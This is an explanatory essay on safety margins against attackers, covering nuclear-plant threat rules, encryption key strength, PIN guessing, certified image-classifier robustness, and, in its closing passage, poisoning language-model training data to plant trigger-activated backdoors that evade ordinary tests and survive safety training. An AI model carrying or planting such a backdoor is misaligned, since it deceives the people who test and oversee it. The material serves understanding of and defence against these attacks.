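The NRC's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007) describes the design basis threat as the largest adversary that private security forces can reasonably be expected to defend against. Private guards cannot legally own the most powerful weapons, so the NRC considered it unreasonable to require a defense that would need them. The NRC denied that it had based the threat on cost, since the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate. But in 2003 it had asked the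 industry what defenses against particular weapons would cost, and the 2007 rule imposed requirements similar to those of 2003.

There is a good case for dividing the work this way, since a power company should not need an army. The NRC expects police, intelligence agencies and the military to deal with stronger attacks, but it refused to define where the owner's responsibility ends and the government's begins, calling a fixed boundary neither possible nor desirable. The mock attacks also do not directly test how outside forces would respond. The plant need not be able to defeat attacks that are stronger than the declared threat but weaker than an attack by a foreign army, and the exercises do not show that anyone else would defeat them in time.

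### Enemies of the United States and aircraft

The regulation 10 CFR 50.13, which dates from 1967 and is older than the design basis threat, exempts plants from protecting against attacks by an "enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". It arose from a dispute over whether a proposed reactor should be able to withstand a missile from Cuba. Regulators reasoned that defense against foreign militaries was the government's job and that a civilian plant could not be built to resist every modern weapon.

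The words "or other person" leave room for argument. In 1994 the industry claimed that a vehicle bomb would count as an attack by an enemy of the United States. The NRC rejected this because people inside the country could build such a bomb without foreign help. In 2003 the industry made the same argument about certain weapons, and one commissioner agreed that the two weapons removed from the threat were typical of such an enemy. Some AI developers make a similar exclusion for state-backed hackers. Excluding an attack because of who carries it out can settle who is responsible for the defense, but it does not make the attack any weaker.

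The 2007 rule also left out deliberate aircraft crashes. The NRC argued that stopping aircraft was a job for the military and other federal agencies, and that it had already ordered plants to prepare for the large fires and explosions a crash could cause. Its engineering studies of a limited number of plants found that a crash was unlikely to both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

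Critics thought it strange to exclude the method used on September 11, and some wanted the NRC to require shields of steel beams and cables around reactors, a proposal nicknamed "beamhenge". GAO notes that the original plan for the September 11 attacks included nuclear plants among its targets. According to Lyman, the plotters dropped the idea of hitting a plant near New York partly because they wrongly believed that its airspace was protected. A limit that didn't exist may have helped to save the plant, though it could do so only while the attackers believed in it.

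In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the rule by the consumer group Public Citizen and others, which left the exclusion in place. The court considered whether the NRC had acted lawfully and given adequate reasons, not whether a reactor would survive a crash.

The NRC dealt with that second question for new reactors in a separate rule the same year. Designers had to assess the impact of a large commercial aircraft. They had to show that, with less reliance on the plant's operators, the core would stay cooled or the containment intact, and the spent fuel would stay safe. Building in this margin is sounder than asking guards to stop an airliner, because an airliner, like a truck, can carry only a limited amount of weight and fuel, and engineers can calculate the load and build for it.

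Under *The Sunset Rule* (NRC, 2026), that requirement lapses on April 8, 2027 unless the NRC extends it. The NRC argues that the requirement was never necessary for adequate protection, and that stronger cockpit doors and airport security have made an attack with a hijacked aircraft much less likely. Cockpit doors make a hijacking harder, but they do not reduce the force of the crash if one succeeds. The NRC also expects protection to cost much more for some new designs, because they may not have the heavy containment of older reactors. Commenters objected that the remaining rules concern the response to a crash more than the design of the reactor. The NRC acknowledged a slight difference in purpose and promised a full analysis of costs and benefits before removing the requirement.

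### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its reactor security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". The following April, the commissioners voted to phase out NRC-led mock attacks by 2028. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) reports that plants will then run the exercises themselves and NRC staff will observe one. The staff had recommended two exercises and giving plants the option of a larger part in planning the scenarios.

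The NRC (2026) defends the new process as a better use of resources and says it will keep the power to review and approve scenarios. Lyman objects that plants will have many chances to tilt the exercises in their favor. He seems right that a pass will be weaker evidence, because the organization that benefits from a pass will also run the attack.

In June, the NRC (2026) also proposed a broad revision of its security rules. Plants would still have to protect against the design basis threat, but they would no longer need at least ten armed responders. They could rely partly on police or other outside forces, or entirely on them with the commissioners' approval. A plant that replaces on-site guards with police 20 minutes away needs barriers that can hold for longer than that. gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026), a trade news article from late October, calls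 a different rule the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the president's order, so the security proposal was apparently still pending then.

Plants must currently prevent significant damage to the core and sabotage of spent fuel. The proposal would also replace this goal with keeping any release of radiation below set doses. Lyman warns that a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 would then no longer count as radiological sabotage. The NRC expects existing reactors to meet the new goal by continuing to prevent core damage.

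An owner could go further and try to show that the attackers in the design basis threat cannot cause a release above those doses. If the owner showed this without relying on guards, operators or alarms, the plant would be exempt from most of the physical security rules, including the one on armed responders. That would be reasonable for a reactor with too little radioactive material to exceed the doses whatever intruders did. But if the result depends on which tools those attackers are assumed to carry, omitting a tool could leave a plant with no armed guards, whereas today it would leave the plant with too few.

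## Encryption keys and PIN codes

An encryption key is a secret number that a computer uses to scramble and unscramble data. An attacker without the key can try to guess it, so the load on the key is the number of guesses the attacker makes. Cryptographers measure the length of a key in bits. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all.

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, fewer than a 14-bit key, yet banks have relied on PINs for decades. A tiny safety margin is enough because a thief at a cash machine typically gets three guesses before the bank blocks the card. An attacker who has copied an encrypted file can guess as fast as their computers allow, so the encryption key needs a huge margin.

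### The machine that broke DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, uses 56-bit keys, of which there are about 72 quadrillion. For years the main obstacle to trying them all was the price of a fast enough computer. In 1998 the publisher O'Reilly, announcing a book on the subject, noted that scientists had argued for twenty years that this price was too low to keep DES secure.

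That year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, settled the argument by building a machine that only tested DES keys. The machine took less than a year to build and cost less than $250,000. It tested 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a challenge message after 56 hours. In earlier challenges, up to 22,000 volunteers had linked more than 50,000 processors over the internet to do the same job.

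EFF was a little lucky to find the key in 56 hours, because its machine had tried only about a quarter of the keys by then. A complete search would have taken nine or ten days. But a second machine would have cost less than the first. Rambus, which now owns one of the companies that designed the machine, reports that most of the money went on research and design that nobody would have to repeat. In January 1999, EFF and a worldwide team tested 240 billion keys a second and found another DES key in just under 23 hours (EFF 1999).

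John Gilmore, who led the project, expected chip prices to keep falling and thought a teenager might build such a machine within five years. A key stays the same length until somebody replaces it, so it gives less protection each year as the price of computing falls.

Lengthening a key from 56 to 128 bits makes an attacker's search through all possible keys about 5 billion trillion times longer, but adds very little work for the owner's computer. The owner of a building, by contrast, has to spend substantial money on stronger columns and more land to get a larger safety margin.

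### Does physics forbid the search?

Suppose an attacker can make a billion billion (10^18) guesses a second, about 11 million times as many as EFF's machine in 1998. The last column of the table gives the least energy an ordinary computer would need at room temperature just to count through the keys, without testing any.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Minimum energy to count through them |
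|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7 × 10^16 | 0.07 seconds | 0.0002 joules |
| 128 bits | 3 × 10^38 | 10^13 years | 10^18 joules |
| 256 bits | 10^77 | 4 × 10^51 years | 3 × 10^56 joules |

People often cite energy figures like these to argue that physics makes a search of 128-bit keys impossible. They rely on a 1961 result by the physicist Rolf Landauer that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, this Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A counter has to overwrite at least one bit each time it advances, so counting to 2^128 takes at least 2^128 times that amount, or about 10^18 joules.

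That energy is about 270 terawatt-hours, a little under 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it would cost $27 billion, which a rich government could pay. So the Landauer limit doesn't rule out a search of 128-bit keys.

Trying every 128-bit key is ruled out today because real machines use far more energy than the theoretical minimum, the Landauer limit. Even Bitcoin mining machines, which are built to make one kind of guess with as little energy as possible, use very roughly 10^-11 joules per guess, a few billion times that limit. At that rate, the search would use as much electricity as the world generates in 30 million years. Like the protection that failed for DES, this one depends on the cost of guessing, but that cost would have to fall much further.

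Counting through all 2^256 values of a 256-bit key at room temperature would take the whole output of the Sun for about 3 × 10^22 years, some two trillion times the age of the universe. A computer at 3 kelvins, close to the temperature of deep space, would still need a hundredth of that energy.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase anything. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed that a machine can in principle carry out any computation in reversible steps, keeping enough information to run backward from any point. Such a machine has no fixed minimum energy per step. Nobody has built one that could search for keys on anywhere near this scale, but because one is possible in principle, the calculation about the Sun doesn't prove the search is impossible.

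A better argument for 256-bit keys is based on limits on matter and time rather than energy. Even if every atom in the Earth could try a billion keys a second without using energy, searching all the keys would take nearly 30 billion years.

### Shortcuts

All of these calculations assume that the attacker has to try the keys one by one. Physics and cost limit how many operations an attacker can perform, but a better algorithm may find the same key with far fewer operations. The safety margin then shrinks even though the attacker's limit hasn't changed.

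RSA, one of the most widely used methods of public-key encryption, shows how large the difference can be. In a public-key system, anyone may know the key that encrypts a message, but only the owner has the private key that decrypts it. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. In the common version, RSA-2048, the product is 2,048 bits long and each prime is about 1,024 bits, so trying possible primes one by one would be even more hopeless than searching through 256-bit keys.

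*Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that the best known method for factoring an RSA-2048 key on an ordinary computer takes about 2^112 operations, which is why NIST rates RSA-2048 as equivalent to a 112-bit key. At 10^18 operations a second, that would take about 160 million years. But RSA's safety depends on nobody finding a better way to factor, and no law of physics prevents someone from finding one.

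A quantum computer could use a much better algorithm, published by the mathematician Peter Shor in 1994, to factor large numbers quickly. The algorithm also works against elliptic-curve cryptography, a second family of public-key methods, which uses shorter keys of around 256 bits. According to *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026), breaking RSA-2048 would take about a billion Toffoli gates, a basic quantum operation, and breaking elliptic-curve keys about 100 million. A billion is around 2^30, compared with 2^112 for an ordinary computer attacking RSA-2048.

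A 256-bit elliptic-curve key is harder to break than an RSA-2048 key on an ordinary computer, where it takes about 2^128 operations. On a quantum computer it is easier to break, because the attack needs only a tenth as many gates as an attack on RSA-2048. The size of the margin therefore depends on which algorithm the attacker can run.

For now, the size of quantum computers limits this attack. They store information in qubits, which make so many errors that a machine has to combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* lists an older estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 20 million physical qubits running for 8 hours. Researchers have since cut the estimated number of logical qubits needed from about 6,200 to about 1,400.

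Estimates from 2026 are much lower, for several kinds of hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers superconducting circuits, and *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) covers individual atoms. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) covers "cat qubits", superconducting circuits in which one of the two main kinds of error is rare.

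| Hardware | Physical qubits to break RSA-2048 | Physical qubits to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuits (March 2026) | – | about 500,000 |
| Atoms (March 2026) | 67,000 to 102,000 | 19,000 to 26,000 |
| Cat qubits (October 2026) | 22,593 for 3.14 days, or about 611,000 for 1.25 hours | at most 30,000 for 1 hour |

Part of this drop comes from better algorithms and part from more optimistic assumptions about the hardware, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* mentions one design that would break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits. It would take nearly a month and require each qubit to connect to ten others, in a layout that nobody can build on a flat chip. The paper describes a design with half a million qubits and simpler connections as better understood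 and probably more feasible.

No existing quantum computer is large enough for any of these attacks. But a defender who had assumed an attack would need 20 million qubits would have lost most of that margin without anyone building a bigger machine.

AES, the standard that replaced DES, is much less exposed to quantum attack. It is a symmetric cipher, in which both sides share the same secret key, and Shor's algorithm does not work on it. The best general quantum method, Grover's algorithm, finds a 128-bit key in about 2^64 steps. At a million steps a second, that takes more than 500,000 years, and a hundred machines are only ten times as fast as one. Doubling the key length to 256 bits restores the original margin.

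### Weaknesses that AI models found in 2026

Cryptographers have long worried that someone would find a new shortcut, and in 2026 AI models began to find them. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed in July with a model named Claude Mythos Preview. One is on HAWK, a digital signature method that its designers hope will resist quantum computers, and the other is on a shortened version of AES.

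SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the first attack recovered a key from HAWK-256, a small test version, in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a single 96-core server. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026) notes that the estimated security of the larger HAWK-512 fell from 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to as little as 81. With computing speed unchanged at 10^18 operations a second, this cuts the time for an attack from about 10^13 years to 10 million years at 108 bits, or 28 days at 81 bits.

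*Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each of the two discoveries cost about $100,000. EFF's machine had to start again for every new DES key, but a mathematical shortcut works on every key of the same kind, and anyone who learns it can use it. The cost of finding a shortcut is therefore a poor guide to the cost of each later attack.

The AES result did much less damage. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and the new attack reaches only seven of them. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier attack it builds on, but the victim would still have to encrypt an impractical amount of data at the attacker's request. The remaining three rounds are a margin that the designers included because they could not know what future attackers would discover. Schneier (2026) argues in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that cryptographers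 assume there will be breakthroughs when they design an algorithm, so even a sensational research result may be far from breaking real traffic.

Aumasson gives several reasons to expect symmetric ciphers such as AES to resist attack. Their designers remove the mathematical structure that an attacker could exploit. Nearly all attacks on them are variations on one technique, which researchers have spent thousands of hours exploring. The model also found no stronger attack on AES, which he considers perhaps the more significant result. These are good reasons, but they come from experience and don't prove that the ciphers are secure.

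He went further and predicted that language models would not break any established cryptographic scheme. That prediction looked less likely to hold four months later, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on December 5 that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

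The affected methods are probably public-key ones, because both companies urge a faster move to "post-quantum" cryptography, new public-key standards from NIST that rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. BagheeraAltered (2026), in the security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where*, reports that the Chrome browser will stop trusting one common type of elliptic-curve key for website certificates in March 2027. That could hint at which methods are affected, but browser makers already had reason to retire such keys because of quantum computers.

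The newsletter also points out that the companies have not disclosed what an attack would cost or whether it needs a quantum computer. Without those two facts, outsiders cannot calculate how much margin is left. Officials see no immediate threat, but *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

The National Security Agency (NSA) protects the US government's most sensitive systems and also breaks foreign codes. On December 2, NSA (2026) cited the discoveries and advised the operators of those systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. Someone who encrypts a message that must stay secret for twenty years therefore needs a margin against every computer and algorithm of the next twenty years. Replacing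 the cipher later protects only new messages, because the attacker already has a copy of the old ones.

Nobody has proved that the replacements are free of shortcuts either. In late November Anthropic published four papers that an internal research version of Claude had produced on the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), one paper describes a new quantum attack that would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of the standards.

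The NSA also wants systems to have "cryptographic agility", meaning that their owners can change the algorithm without replacing the equipment, which is sensible when nobody can measure the danger. Agility is hardest to achieve in devices that check their built-in software with an algorithm fixed in the hardware, and the NSA warns that some of these may need replacing. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

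### Three guesses at a PIN

EFF's 1998 machine could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in about a tenth of a microsecond. That speed would have been useless at a cash machine, where its owner would have had only three guesses. Three guesses at a random PIN have a 0.03% chance of success. Faster computers, quantum algorithms and new mathematics don't change those odds, because the bank decides how many guesses to accept.

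The calculation assumes that the PIN is random. In *A birthday present every eleven wallets?*, Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson (2012) published the first estimates of how hard it is to guess PINs that people choose themselves. Banks don't publish their customers' PINs, so the researchers used two large collections of four-digit codes that people had chosen as online passwords and to unlock smartphones. They built a statistical model of these choices and combined it with a survey of more than 1,100 bank customers.

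Help Net Security's *Self-selected PINs aren't that hard to guess* reports that about 64% of customers used a PIN that was close to random. Another 23% used a date, and nearly a third of these used their own birthday. It also reports that more than 99% of customers carried something showing their birth date with their cards, so a thief who steals a wallet usually also gets the best clue to the PIN. A thief who knows the birth date and guesses in the best order succeeds around 9% of the time, well over a hundred times as often as against random PINs.

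In practice that is about one wallet in 11, or one in 18 if the bank refuses obvious PINs such as 1111 and 1234. These estimates come from a model and self-reported data, so the exact figures could be somewhat off, but the gap between 0.03% and several percent is too wide for that to matter much.

In all of these cases, the bank's limit kept the attacker from getting extra guesses, but each guess was far more likely to be correct. A bank could restore the original odds by issuing random PINs and not letting customers change them, though some customers would then write the PIN down and keep it in the same wallet as the card.

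### Many cards, and guesses without a limit

A limit of three guesses applies to each card, so a thief who steals more cards gets more guesses. Thieves usually don't care which account they get into. The table gives the chance of getting into at least one. The middle column assumes one card in each wallet and three guesses at a random PIN. The right-hand column uses the figure of one success in 18 for PINs that customers chose themselves.

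| Stolen wallets | Random PINs | PINs chosen by customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 44% |
| 100 | 3% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 26% | almost certain |
| 10,000 | 95% | almost certain |

The risk to any one cardholder is the same in every row, but a bank with millions of customers has to consider the total. Its main protection is the work and danger of stealing wallets one at a time, the kind of per-victim burden that Herley considers a serious obstacle for criminals.

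That obstacle can disappear online. An attacker with a list of a million usernames can try one popular code on each account, so that no account records more than one wrong guess. To notice this, the bank has to count guesses across all accounts and work out which ones come from the same source. Attempt limits on AI services have the same difficulty. Stricter limits on each account don't stop this attack, and they let a stranger lock customers out by entering wrong codes on purpose.

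Long keys protect much better than PINs against an attacker with many targets. Suppose an attacker has a billion messages that all begin with the same known words, each encrypted with a different 128-bit key. The attacker can check each guess against all the messages at once, so finding any one of the keys takes about a billionth as long as finding a particular key. At 10^18 guesses a second, finding one would still take about 10,000 years.

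A PIN has no such reserve, so its security depends on the bank's control over guessing. An offline attack, like the one on passwords that Rescorla and Korver describe, removes that control. An attacker who has copied a scrambled version of a four-digit PIN and any secret used to scramble it can find the PIN almost at once. Slowing down each guess works well for strong passwords but hardly helps here. Even at one second per guess, the attacker could try all 10,000 codes in less than three hours.

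Designers therefore try to make sure that nobody can copy everything needed to check a guess. Many phones combine the PIN with a long random key locked inside a chip. A copy of the phone's encrypted storage is useless without that chip, so the attacker has to guess the PIN on the phone itself. The chip limits the number of guesses by counting the wrong ones and either imposing longer waits as they add up or erasing the data.

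This arrangement is only as strong as the chip. An attacker who can read the long key out of it, or reset its counter, needs to try at most 10,000 codes. A phone owner who doesn't want to depend on the chip needs a longer code, which would have to contain 39 random digits to match a 128-bit key.

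## Image classifiers certified against small changes

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "cat" or "stop sign". Most are neural networks, which learn the labels from examples. In the early 2010s, researchers found that they could make a network mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. They call such a picture an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that these changes take little computation to find but rarely happen by chance. A classifier can therefore work well with a dirty lens and still fail against someone who searches for the worst possible change.

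For years, researchers tested new defenses against known attacks, and then better attacks defeated those defenses. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 defenses that later tests found weaker than first reported. Some researchers turned instead to certificates. A certificate is a proof that a classifier's label for a picture will stay the same under any change smaller than a stated size, called the radius. It holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. The size of the change is the load, and the radius is a proven capacity. The load has no cap, because the proof doesn't prevent an attacker from making a larger change.

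### Measuring a change by its size

To test a classifier on altered pictures, a researcher needs to know the right label for each one. If the change is small enough, the right label stays the same, so any other answer is an error and nobody has to check the picture by eye. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that a precise limit on the size of the change also lets other researchers prove a claimed defense wrong.

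The L2 norm, a common measure of the size of a change, works like straight-line distance on a map. A color picture stores three numbers for each pixel, giving the brightness of red, green and blue, which run from 0 to 1 in these calculations. The researcher squares the change in every number, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Changing one number from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1, and so does changing 100 numbers by 0.1 each.

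### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is the best-known way to produce a certificate. Earlier papers had proposed it, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest radius it can guarantee.

The owner starts with any classifier and makes many copies of the picture. In each copy, the owner adds random noise to every number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. If pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label and pB is the probability that it gets the runner-up, the radius is

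R = (s/2)(F(pA) − F(pB)).

F is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, F(0.99) is about 2.33 and F(0.01) is about −2.33. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The formula is easiest to derive with two labels. Suppose the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat" and 1% "dog". The copies form a cloud around the original picture, and an attacker who changes the picture moves the whole cloud by the same amount. The answer changes only if at least half of the moved cloud gets the label "dog".

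Cohen and colleagues showed that, of all the classifiers that fit the 99%, the easiest for the attacker is one with a flat boundary between "cat" and "dog", at right angles to the attacker's change. If 99% of the cloud is on the "cat" side, that boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the center. The attacker has to move the center that far to put half the cloud on the "dog" side. Fooling any other classifier that fits the 99% takes a change at least as large, so the owner does not need to know how the network works. The vote shares alone cannot prove a larger radius, because the classifier might be the one with the flat boundary.

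The owner has to estimate pA from a sample, and typically accepts a 0.1% chance that the estimate is too high. This limits the radius, because even if all of 100,000 copies get the same label, the owner can conclude only that pA is at least 0.99993. When s is 0.5, that gives a radius of about 1.9. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognize. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the classifiers that Cohen and colleagues tested labeled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly with s = 0.25, but only 44% with s = 1.

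A change of size 1.16 is tiny. A 224 by 224 pixel picture contains about 150,000 numbers. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each number moves by less than one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, which nobody could see. If the attacker changes only 1,000 of the numbers, each can move by about 9 steps. The certificate does not cover turning a single black pixel white, which is a change of size 1.73. The noise in each copy is about 170 times as large as the certified change, which is why it can mask the attacker's change.

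### The best certificates so far

Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. Smoothing produces most of the highest accuracies. Ordinary classifiers handle noisy pictures badly, so Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025) first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise, and then train the classifier on the cleaned pictures that are most likely to mislead it. Lei, Berner and colleagues (*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, 2025) train one network to recognize noisy pictures directly, which is much faster.

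Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, certify pictures without noise by building a network whose scores cannot change by more than the picture does. The top score's lead over the runner-up, divided by the square root of 2, is therefore a certified radius. Brau and colleagues show why the special design is needed. For one picture, a change of only about 0.07 erased an ordinary network's lead of 10.2, while a network with limited sensitivity had a certified radius of 0.24.

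The table gives the highest certified accuracy from these three papers at several radii. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten categories.

| Test pictures | Radius | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 73.4% | Lei and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 62.8% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 46.6% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
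| ImageNet | 0.5 | 74% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 64% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 40% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 29% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |

The ImageNet figures come from only 100 pictures, so they could be off by about ten percentage points. Lei and colleagues tested 500 pictures and certified 51.2% of them at radius 1.0. Both results are well above the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached in 2019. The network that Hu and colleagues trained for this radius reached only 22.4%, but its certificates don't rely on sampling, so an unlucky sample can't make them wrong.

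*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 85% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, but that figure isn't comparable. The paper measures the radius by adding up the changes to all the numbers in the image, so a radius of 1.0 allows the attacker much smaller changes. The method also relies on an approximation of the network.

Smoothing takes a lot of computing. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture, which takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for 50,000 pictures, or nearly two minutes each.

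### Certified but wrong

A certificate shows only that small changes to a picture won't change its label, so the label can still be wrong. A classifier that labeled every picture "cat" would get a certificate for every picture. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a picture can get a certificate after an attacker has altered it, in which case the certificate applies to the wrong label. They also argue that owners should not show certificates to outsiders, because an attacker who knows the certified radius can skip changes too small to alter the label.

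The software that calculates certificates can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an attack on one such program. The researchers trained an ordinary network to read handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the numbers in one layer and doubled those in the next, which did not meaningfully change the network's sensitivity. The program then reported that 98.42% of the test pictures were correctly labeled and safe at a radius of 1.58, though the network had no special protection.

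### Do attackers keep to small changes?

Even when the certificate and the label are both correct, the certificate helps only if the attacker's change is smaller than the radius. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed well over fifty papers on defenses and found that nearly all assumed the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it by no more than a set amount. The papers often presented this as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real attacker who had to follow those rules.

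A popular example of an attack using small changes was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. An attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on any car. People who illegally stream boxing matches get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers don't mind the changes.

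The size of a change is also a poor measure of whether people notice it. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels whose left half is black and right half is white, moving the edge by one pixel can turn 224 black pixels white, a change of size 26. That is more than 20 times the radius of 1.16, though few people would spot the difference. Cullen and colleagues also note that certificates of this kind are unlikely to cover rotated or shifted pictures.

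An attacker who doesn't care which picture is mislabeled can submit unaltered ones until the classifier gets one wrong. The ImageNet classifier with 64% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 mislabels 21% of unaltered pictures, so this would take about five tries on average. Defenses often make this attack easier because they reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. The network that Hu and colleagues trained for radius 1.0 mislabels 59% of unaltered ImageNet pictures.

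Gilmer and colleagues also tested what was then the best defense for handwritten digits, built to withstand a change of up to 0.3 in every pixel. When they altered only the background and left the digit easy to read, the defense failed every time. Even drawing a random line across the picture usually fooled it within about six tries.

The main reply is that a classifier that fails against small changes will fail against larger ones too. Carlini and colleagues consider it almost certain that such a classifier would also fail in more realistic conditions, though they agree that the rules do not match real threats and that passing the test does not prove a system secure. They also value the test as a measure of progress, because people cope with small changes far better than machines do. Ian Goodfellow, who helped write both papers, calls the problem a "toy game" in *Defense Against the Dark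 Arts* (2018) but considers it useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult.

The reply is sound for an attacker who submits image files, since anyone who can make large changes can also make small ones. It is weaker for the stop sign, because an attacker with a sticker cannot set the exact value of each pixel the car's camera records. By this test, much work remains. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) describes even this toy problem as largely unsolved.

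But passing a necessary test may not be worth the loss of ordinary accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended classifier outperformed an undefended one only if attackers who followed the rules were present at least 7.1% of the time.

### Settings that limit the change

Real attackers face limits, but these mostly concern content. A pirated boxing match has to remain watchable, a spam email has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run. Someone disguised to get past a face-recognition camera must not look odd to the guards. All of these limits leave room for very large changes.

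Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service where an attacker's change had to be impossible to notice, and as of 2018 they had found no convincing case. A driver who wants a license plate that looks normal to the police but defeats traffic cameras is not a convincing case, because that driver can buy a clear spray that is meant to make the plate unreadable in photographs.

The best candidates for a real limit on the size of an attacker's changes come from outside image recognition. Gilmer and colleagues say that one study of spam filters gives a realistic reason for limiting how many features of a message the attacker changes. They also suggest that an imperfect malware detector can be useful if it relies on features that are expensive for attackers to alter, in which case the cost limits the changes.

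The owner of an image classifier can't easily limit how much an attacker changes a picture, the way a bank can limit PIN guesses. The classifier receives only the finished picture, and measuring the change would require the original, which the owner could simply classify instead. Researchers have also developed certificates for attacks that add examples to a model's training data, and an owner may have more control over how many examples an outsider can add.

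## Poisoned documents in training data

A language model learns from a very large collection of text, much of it copied from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples to change how a model behaves. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behavior that stays hidden until a trigger, such as a certain phrase, appears in the model's input. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them.

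The load is the number of poisoned documents in the training data. Researchers used to express it as a percentage of the data, which made large training sets look safe.

### Dilution

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarizes an earlier study of this kind. The attacker controlled 0.1% of the text used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Three of the four kinds of behavior the researchers tried to plant lasted through the later training meant to make a model helpful and safe.

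If an attacker must always poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the safety margin grows with the training set. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each of the model's parameters (the numbers it learns), so larger models need more text. Soon 0.1% of that text is more than most attackers could plant. The third column of the table gives this amount in documents of 1,680 tokens each.

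| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Share of the tokens in 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

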